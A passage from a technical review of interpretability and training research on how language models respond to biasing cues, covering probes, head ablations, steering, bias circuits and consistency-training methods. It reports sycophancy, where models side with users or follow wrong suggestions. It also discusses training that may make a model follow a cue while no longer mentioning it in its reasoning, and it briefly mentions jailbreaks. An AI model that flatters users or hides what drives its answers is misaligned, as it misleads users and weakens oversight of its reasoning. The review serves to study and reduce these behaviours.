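The sensitivity score may partly measure difficulty. A probe trained to predict the correctness of Qwen's answers identified the sensitive problems slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.766 compared with 0.760. After the researchers removed the part of the sensitivity score that this probe explained, the AUROC was still 0.738, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. A classifier based only on the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727, which can't be reliably distinguished from 0.760 with 135 problems. Mishra and colleagues sensibly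 recommend comparing activation probes with such simple baselines.

The evidence for transfer is weak:

| Test of transfer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 15 new problems, two cue types together | 0.820 |
| The 5 new problems with same-unit distractors | 0.667 |
| The 10 new problems with equivalent units | 0.688 |
| Trained on irrelevant quantities, tested on same-unit distractors | 0.451 |
| Trained on same-unit distractors, tested on irrelevant quantities | 0.511 |

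The first figure is higher than the next two because the probe gave high scores to the equivalent-units problems, most of which were sensitive. It could do that by recognising the type of cue. Even in the main test, 71% of held-out problems resembled a training problem in structure. When the researchers held out whole areas of physics, the AUROC was 0.750, but it averaged 0.734 even with shuffled labels. This suggests either a leak between training and test data or a shuffle that differed from the paper's description.

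### Four heads in one layer

Mishra and colleagues also looked for attention heads responsible for the sensitivity, using 20 strongly sensitive problems with same-unit distractors. Disabling four heads at layer 16 of Qwen removed 187% of S on average, and head 11 accounted for nearly all of this. Random changes of the same size removed 2%. Accuracy on 40 other problems went from 70.0% to 71.3%, so the edit did not simply damage the model.

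A figure above 100% means the edit overshot. A model that ignored the cue would have an S of 0, but an S of 2 would become about −1.7, so the other versions would now make the correct answer more probable than the first version does. The researchers describe the sensitivity as cancelled, but in many cases the edit seems to have reversed it. A reversal counts as no sensitivity under the definition of S.

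They also describe the effect as one layer wide, because disabling head 11 at layers 15 and 17 had much less effect. But heads that share a number in different layers are unrelated components, so the comparison supports the importance of this one head and gives little evidence about how many layers any wider process spans.

The same four heads mattered for irrelevant quantities, but disabling them removed less than 35% of S on four of the five equivalent-units problems. In Llama, the estimate for a similar edit was too uncertain to interpret. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason, the edit removed only 9%.

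### Four families of cognitive bias

*CogBias* covers biases that psychologists first described in people, and some that come from how developers train models. Its judgement family includes anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The information-processing family concerns how a prompt presents its content, the social family includes stereotypes, and the response family includes favouring the first option in a list.

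In tests with paired prompts, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B all chose the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. When the models judged which of two responses was better, the order of the responses affected GPT-4o-mini's choice in 30% of cases, Llama's in 56% and Qwen's in 66%. Some of the judgement pairs are more debatable. For example, one biased prompt adds that a competitor's similar product has just succeeded, which makes it reasonable to expect a planned product to succeed too.

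The researchers trained probes on the two open models to separate biased prompts from control prompts. In their first design, only the control prompts included an instruction to think carefully and rely on facts. The probes were over 99% accurate even in the earliest layers, and the researchers correctly concluded that the probes were detecting the instruction.

In the second design, both prompts contain a short passage of "Reasoning Guidance" with the same number of tokens, and the two passages give opposite advice. For option order, one suggests that items listed first may deserve closer consideration, and the other warns that order does not reliably indicate quality. Averaged over all layers, the accuracy of the new probes was:

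| Family | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Information processing | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Social | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| Response | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The mean of these eight figures is the paper's headline result of 97.8%.

### What the 97.8% measures

The second design is better because a probe can no longer succeed by detecting which prompt has an instruction or which is longer. Keeping both prompts of a pair on the same side of the train–test split also prevents some leakage, and shuffling the labels rules out chance. But the two passages still use different words, each family repeats the same passages across its questions, and none of the controls varies the wording. A probe could therefore get every prompt right by detecting a trace of "may deserve closer consideration".

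The researchers had argued that near-perfect accuracy in early layers is a sign that probes are detecting surface wording. The second design has the same problem by that standard. Probe accuracy averages 99.8% over 80 layers, so even the worst layer must be at least 85% accurate, and Llama's best layer for social bias is layer 2. The researchers also report that directions from distant layers became less similar under the new design, which would be expected if the probes now detected something deeper. However, they give average cosine similarities of 0.14 to 0.18 for the old design and only "below 0.3" for distant layers in the new one, so these figures don't show a drop.

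More importantly, the probes' labels record which advice the prompt contained, regardless of how the model answered. The 97.8% therefore measures how well the probes detect the biased advice, not whether that advice changed the answer. The researchers also applied the probes to each token as the models wrote their responses, but again tested whether the scores revealed the type of prompt. To measure the advice's effect, they could include the biased advice in every prompt, paraphrased in many ways, and train a probe to separate biased from unbiased answers.

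*CogBias* also reports that probes trained on one model fail on the other, with 49.7% accuracy, and that the two models' bias directions are almost perpendicular. These results are weak evidence about whether the models represent the biases in the same way, because the researchers did not first align the two models' activations, a step Xu and colleagues took with their AI judges.

### Steering against cognitive biases

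The researchers steered both models against the difference of means, scaled to length 1. They report a 26% to 32% reduction in the share of biased responses, but random directions worked about as well. The bias directions lowered the share by 0.116 to 0.130 at a strength of 1.5, and random directions lowered it by 0.087 to 0.145. None of the eight comparisons between bias and random directions was statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three. The paper nevertheless describes the advantage of the bias directions as consistent. A direction from one family also reduced bias in the others almost as much as in its own. The simplest explanation is that disturbing the activations in almost any way makes responses less biased by these measures.

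Another problem with the claim that steering preserves ability is that the researchers measured bias and ability at different steering strengths. The last column gives the average change over 25 benchmarks.

| Model and family | Strength for the main bias result | Strength in the ability tests | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgement | 2.6 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Llama, information processing | 3.0 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
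| Llama, social | 1.7 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Llama, response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, judgement | 3.0 | 2.2 | −19.0 |
| Qwen, information processing | 3.0 | 1.8 | −10.8 |
| Qwen, social | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen, response | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.1 |

Llama kept its abilities at a strength of 0.1, where the share of biased responses fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. The table does not cover Llama's abilities at the strengths that produced the main result, but the losses in Qwen are a reason to expect damage. In an early trial with ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, a strength of 0.5 cut accuracy from 100% to 6.7%.

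### Directions and circuits

A direction describes how activations differ at one point in a model, but not what produced the difference. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) instead looks for the circuit that produces anchoring, meaning a set of components and the connections between them.

The two descriptions are related because each activation is a running sum. The last token is the same in a clean and a biased input, so its starting vector cancels, and the displacement d along a direction v is

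v·d = sum of v·Δa over all heads + sum of v·Δm over all MLPs

where Δa and Δm are the changes in what each head and MLP adds at that position. Leaving out constant terms, a head's output is in turn a sum over the tokens it attends to:

a = A₁x₁W + A₂x₂W + … + AₙxₙW

Eshuijs and colleagues trace a label back to particular words by giving each token i the score Aᵢ(xᵢW·v), summed over the most influential heads. Here Aᵢ is the attention paid to the token, xᵢ is the token's activation, W is the head's weight matrix, and v is the output vector for one label minus that for the other. In a review that ends "4/10", the "10" scores higher than the "4" because the rating is not complete until the "10".

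These sums cover only direct contributions at the last token. The first MLP affects the label by changing the name's activation, which a label head reads later, so it would not appear in the first sum. Finding such indirect steps requires patching.

Circuits can also show that biases with different directions share a mechanism. In the multiple-choice experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for different cues had little in common, yet steering with one often corrected answers that another cue had flipped. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation. They took the eight heads that reversed the largest number of flipped answers and replaced their outputs at the last token with those from the clean input. This reversed 69% to 92% of new flips in Llama, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, across four types of cue, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Heads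 chosen without using one type of cue still reversed 60% to 98% of that type's flips in the two models tested. The same few heads therefore seem able to transmit cues that have different directions.

In the physics study, irrelevant quantities and same-unit distractors also share heads but have nearly perpendicular probe directions (a cosine of 0.018). This is weaker evidence for separate representations, because only 35 problems had irrelevant quantities and each activation has 3,584 entries, so even two estimates of the same direction could differ a great deal.

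A direction can also activate a circuit without being part of it. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the activations of Llama's base model from those of a version tuned as an assistant, and added the average difference to the base model's activations at one layer. The steered base model chose the cued option on 87% of test prompts, compared with 78% for the tuned model. The added vector was the same for every prompt, so it could not specify which option to choose. The base model must have determined this from the prompt using its own components. But the steered model answered only 40% of the clean questions correctly, compared with 79% for the tuned model.

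In Qwen2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads, and the heads that Gupta and colleagues found played only a modest role in sycophancy outside multiple-choice questions. They also tested the connection between two groups of heads in Gemma-2-2B. The first group attends to the cued letter, and the second was supposed to pass on the first group's signal, but it also passed on signals from random heads. Resetting a set of heads can therefore show that they matter without showing exactly how they work together.

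## Training models to process biased and clean prompts alike

Unlike steering, consistency training changes a model's weights so that it processes a prompt the same way with or without a surface cue. One version directly trains the model to shrink the gap between its biased and clean activations, which researchers can use to test the prediction that biased answers should then become rarer too. Another version trains only on the model's responses, so researchers can test whether reducing bias also shrinks the gap.

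### Matching responses and matching activations

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the method for which Chua and colleagues built their benchmark of misleading cues, works on responses:

1. Give the model a clean prompt and save its response y.
2. Place y after the biased version of the same prompt.
3. Train the model to make y more probable there.

The loss for one pair is

L(BCT) = −Σ log p(yₜ | biased prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

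summed over the tokens of the response. Nobody has to supply correct answers, but the model also learns to repeat its own mistakes. The responses should come from the model itself. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, also trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on old responses from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

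In the same paper, they introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which uses no responses at all:

1. Run the original model on the clean prompt and save its residual-stream activations at every layer.
2. Run the model in training on the biased prompt.
3. Adjust its weights to reduce the squared distance between the two sets of activations.

The loss is

L(ACT) = average over ℓ and t of ‖h(ℓ, t; biased) − h₀(ℓ, t; clean)‖²

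where h comes from the model in training, h₀ from the original model, ℓ runs over the layers and t over the matched tokens.

The prompts differ in length, so ACT needs a rule for pairing tokens. Irpan and colleagues use the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. If the user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before the question, the matched tokens are the question, the options and the markers that end the user's turn. The cue's tokens have no match in the clean prompt, so they are left out of the loss. Training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge. The rule works less well when the cue is at the end of the prompt, because only the closing markers match.

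Holding the clean activations fixed prevents two unwanted solutions. If training could change both sets of activations, it could reduce the loss by moving the clean activations towards the biased ones, or bring it to zero by giving every prompt the same activations, which would make the model useless. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) notes that because the clean activations are fixed, they can be computed once, before training, and stored.

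### Does a smaller displacement mean less bias?

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the effect of removing the displacement. As Gemma 2 2B read prompts containing a user's wrong suggestion, they replaced its activations with those from the clean prompts, at all layers and prompt tokens. This raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the suggested answer from 49% to 86%.

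The remaining 14% may be almost all ordinary mistakes. This model gets 39% of the clean questions wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested option 13% of the time even without the cue. Removing the whole displacement therefore seems to remove nearly all of the cue's effect. Replacing the activations at layer 20 alone raised avoidance only to 65%, so Irpan and colleagues decided to match all layers.

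Training can only reduce the displacement, so its results are more informative. They trained five models on pairs in which the user prefers a wrong option, then tested them on MMLU:

| Model | Avoids suggestion, original | After ACT | After BCT | Accuracy, original | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
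| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

In the four Gemma models, ACT raised avoidance by 11 to 15 points and BCT by 10 to 13. Irpan and colleagues conclude that both methods also made Gemini less susceptible, but ACT's gain of 0.7 points there is within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. (They also tried both methods against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and BCT generally worked better.)

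So training a model to have a smaller displacement can make it less biased. But in Gemma 3 4B, the distance between biased and clean activations rose during BCT, even though the model became less sycophantic. ACT also hardly reduced BCT's loss. A model can apparently learn to resist a cue without processing the prompt as if the cue were absent. This makes sense if much of the displacement reflects the cue's presence and has little influence on the answer.

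However, the distance they plotted is probably ACT's own loss, which compares the trained model's biased activations with the *original* model's clean ones, rather than the displacement. Suppose training moves a clean activation from 0 to 5 on some axis, and its biased partner from 3 to 6. The displacement shrinks from 3 to 1, but the distance in the loss grows from 3 to 6. Any training that moves activations in general could have this effect. Measuring the activations for both prompts in the trained model would show whether the displacement shrank.

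### Four places to match

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added two methods in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. One matches the values inside each MLP, and the other matches how each attention head distributes its attention over the tokens. They trained five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on 4,000 sycophancy prompts.

For the first two tests in the next table, the score is the share of questions on which the model picks the cued option when the cue is present, minus the share when the cue is absent. Subtracting removes ordinary mistakes from the measure. In the third test, the model gives its views on subjects such as politics and philosophy, and the score is how often it sides with the user, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. The figures are averages calculated from the five models' individual results.

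| Training | Held-out bias test (points) | Suggested answers on MMLU (points) | Sides with the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 35.0 | 90% |
| BCT (responses) | 23.6 | 32.3 | 79% |
| ACT (residual stream) | 1.1 | 0.4 | 80% |
| MLP values | 5.9 | 3.5 | 84% |
| Attention | 0.5 | 2.7 | 84% |

In the first two tests, matching internal quantities nearly eliminated the cue's effect, while BCT barely reduced it. Irpan and colleagues had found the two approaches about equally good. The two studies' results differ most clearly for Gemma 3 4B, which both tested. Corrected for ordinary mistakes like the one above, Irpan and colleagues' results imply that ACT and BCT each removed a little over 40% of the effect of suggested answers. In Gautam and colleagues' experiment, ACT reduced the effect from 52.0 points to 0.1, and BCT left it at 52.4.

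BCT may have done badly because of how Gautam and colleagues ran it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, reused the same code and noticed that its BCT loss covers the prompt as well as the response, so most of the training goes into predicting the text of the question. For BCT, they also selected learning rates (which set the size of each training step) 10 and 100 times those in the code's own settings. With these rates, BCT removed at least three quarters of the trained cue's effect in Gemma 2 2B. This doesn't explain why ACT worked much better for Gautam and colleagues than for Irpan and colleagues.

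In the third test, models trained with ACT still sided with the user's opinion about 80% of the time, even though they almost completely ignored suggested answers. The training had removed one kind of cue effect but left most of another. BCT's average was similar, mostly because Gemma 3 27B fell from 92% to 46%. The other four models averaged 88%.

For each method, Gautam and colleagues also averaged the change that training caused in Gemma 3 4B's last-token activations on identical prompts. At layer 13, the changes from the three internal methods had average cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 with one another, while the change from BCT was nearly perpendicular to them. The researchers conclude that BCT learns a distinct correction. But BCT had not made this model less biased on MMLU, so the direction of its change is weak evidence about how successful response training works.

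In another experiment, they copied a single activation from the ACT model into the original model at layer 26. This recovered 78% of the answers that training had corrected. They take this as a sign that the correction is concentrated in one place, although an activation so late in the network may just contain the new answer.

### Correct cues and new positions

Both losses reach their minimum when the model ignores the cue, whether or not the cue is right. To test how this affects useful cues, Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods: BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching. They then took questions that the models answered incorrectly without a cue, and added a cue for either the correct option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both much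 less often, and the drop was about as large for correct cues as for wrong ones.

Trying to eliminate the displacement has a drawback, because ACT penalises any trace of the cue at the matched tokens, including information that might help the model judge whether the suggestion is right. Gupta and colleagues also tried two versions of BCT whose training answers took the cue's correctness into account. These mostly weakened the whole effect without teaching the models when to trust a cue.

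The effect of training also depended on where the cue was. All the training cues came before the question. In Llama, ACT reduced how often the model followed wrong cues by 82% when the cues came before the answer options, but by only 17% when they came after. This comparison included only cues that the original model followed about equally often in both places. A model can therefore have a small displacement on prompts like those in training and still be easy to mislead with the same words placed a few lines later.

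The remaining errors mostly passed through the attention heads that had carried cues before training, much as sycophancy mechanisms persisted in Pandey's experiments. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads. ACT and attention matching mainly changed earlier layers, so they may work partly by reducing what reaches these heads.

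As a control for BCT, Gupta and colleagues trained each model on its own responses to clean prompts, so the training data contained no cues. In Gemma, this achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction on the main test, so much of the improvement there did not depend on pairing biased and clean prompts. In Llama, the same control made the model follow cues more often.

Consistency training assumes that the clean behaviour is worth copying. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first made several models sycophantic by training them on maths conversations in which the assistant always confirmed the user's answer. ACT then raised the sycophancy rate by a further 18.8 points on average, with increases in 18 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but less consistently. Africa and Mani suggest that the models' clean responses were already sycophantic. This is plausible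 for models that have learned to confirm everything, although Africa and Mani's example of a clean prompt states no answer to agree with.

They also trained models to rely on a spurious feature, the mention of "ambiance" in restaurant reviews, which predicted the rating in training but not in the test. On average, reliance on it rose by 9.5 points after ACT and fell by 13.2 points after BCT, but neither method's effect was consistent enough in direction to rule out chance.

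### Following a cue without mentioning it

When a model reasons before it answers, its response to the clean prompt includes reasoning that never mentions the cue. BCT trains the model to reproduce that reasoning, so it penalises a sentence such as "the user suggests C" even if the suggestion is influencing the answer. The model might learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it, which would make the bias harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning.

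In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained both models on questions that included a cue, an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on much harder questions with this cue and five others. For each question, they took one response with the cue and one without. When the answer switched to the cued option, they counted how often the response given with the cue contained anything that would make no sense without it.

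After BCT, this share fell substantially in both models, both for the trained cue and on average across the other cues. In a control that trained on two copies of the clean prompt, the share stayed close to its original level, so the drop comes from pairing biased prompts with clean responses.

But the measure also counts switches that happen by chance, and there were probably many of these, because the models got at least three quarters of the questions wrong. Suppose a cue causes 20 switches and the model mentions the cue in all of them, while chance causes another 10 in which it doesn't. The model then mentions the cue in 20 of 30 switches, or 67%. If training eliminates 15 of the switches caused by the cue, the share falls to 5 of 15, or 33%, even though the model still mentions the cue every time it follows it. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their switch rates include chance switches,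 but not that these could make a model appear to conceal the cue's influence when it doesn't.

Their remedy, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), provides some evidence that chance is not the whole explanation. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes responses with higher rewards more likely:

1. Sample 128 responses to the biased prompt and 128 to the clean one.
2. Compute the share that choose the cued option in each set, p(biased) and p(clean).
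3. Give each response to the biased prompt the reward

r = −(p(biased) − p(clean)) × (T − p(biased))

where T is 1 if the response chooses the cued option and 0 otherwise. In their example, a model chooses the cued option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue then gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Once the two rates are equal, every reward is zero. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model loses nothing by discussing the cue. It also puts no direct pressure on the activations to match.

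RMCT reduced switching on the trained cue less than BCT did. On the other cues, the two were about equally effective in Llama, but RMCT did better in GPT-OSS, where BCT made the model more likely to stick to a fake earlier answer. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any of these other cues. So in Llama, the two methods reduced switching on these cues by similar amounts but affected mentions differently, which is hard to explain by chance switches alone. However, GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less often after RMCT too.

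RMCT needed only 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT, but it had to generate 256 responses for each. Equal rates don't guarantee that a model is answering based on the question, because a fixed preference for one letter also brings the two rates together. When Gupta and colleagues used RMCT on Gemma 2 2B without reasoning, the model came to answer D on 54% of clean questions.

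Imran and colleagues did not test ACT or examine activations, so it is an open question whether matching activations also leads models to hide a cue's influence. Researchers could test this using questions on which a trained model no longer mentions the cue. They would apply a probe to activations from before the model settles on an answer and check whether it still distinguishes flipped from resisted answers better on the biased prompts than on the clean versions.
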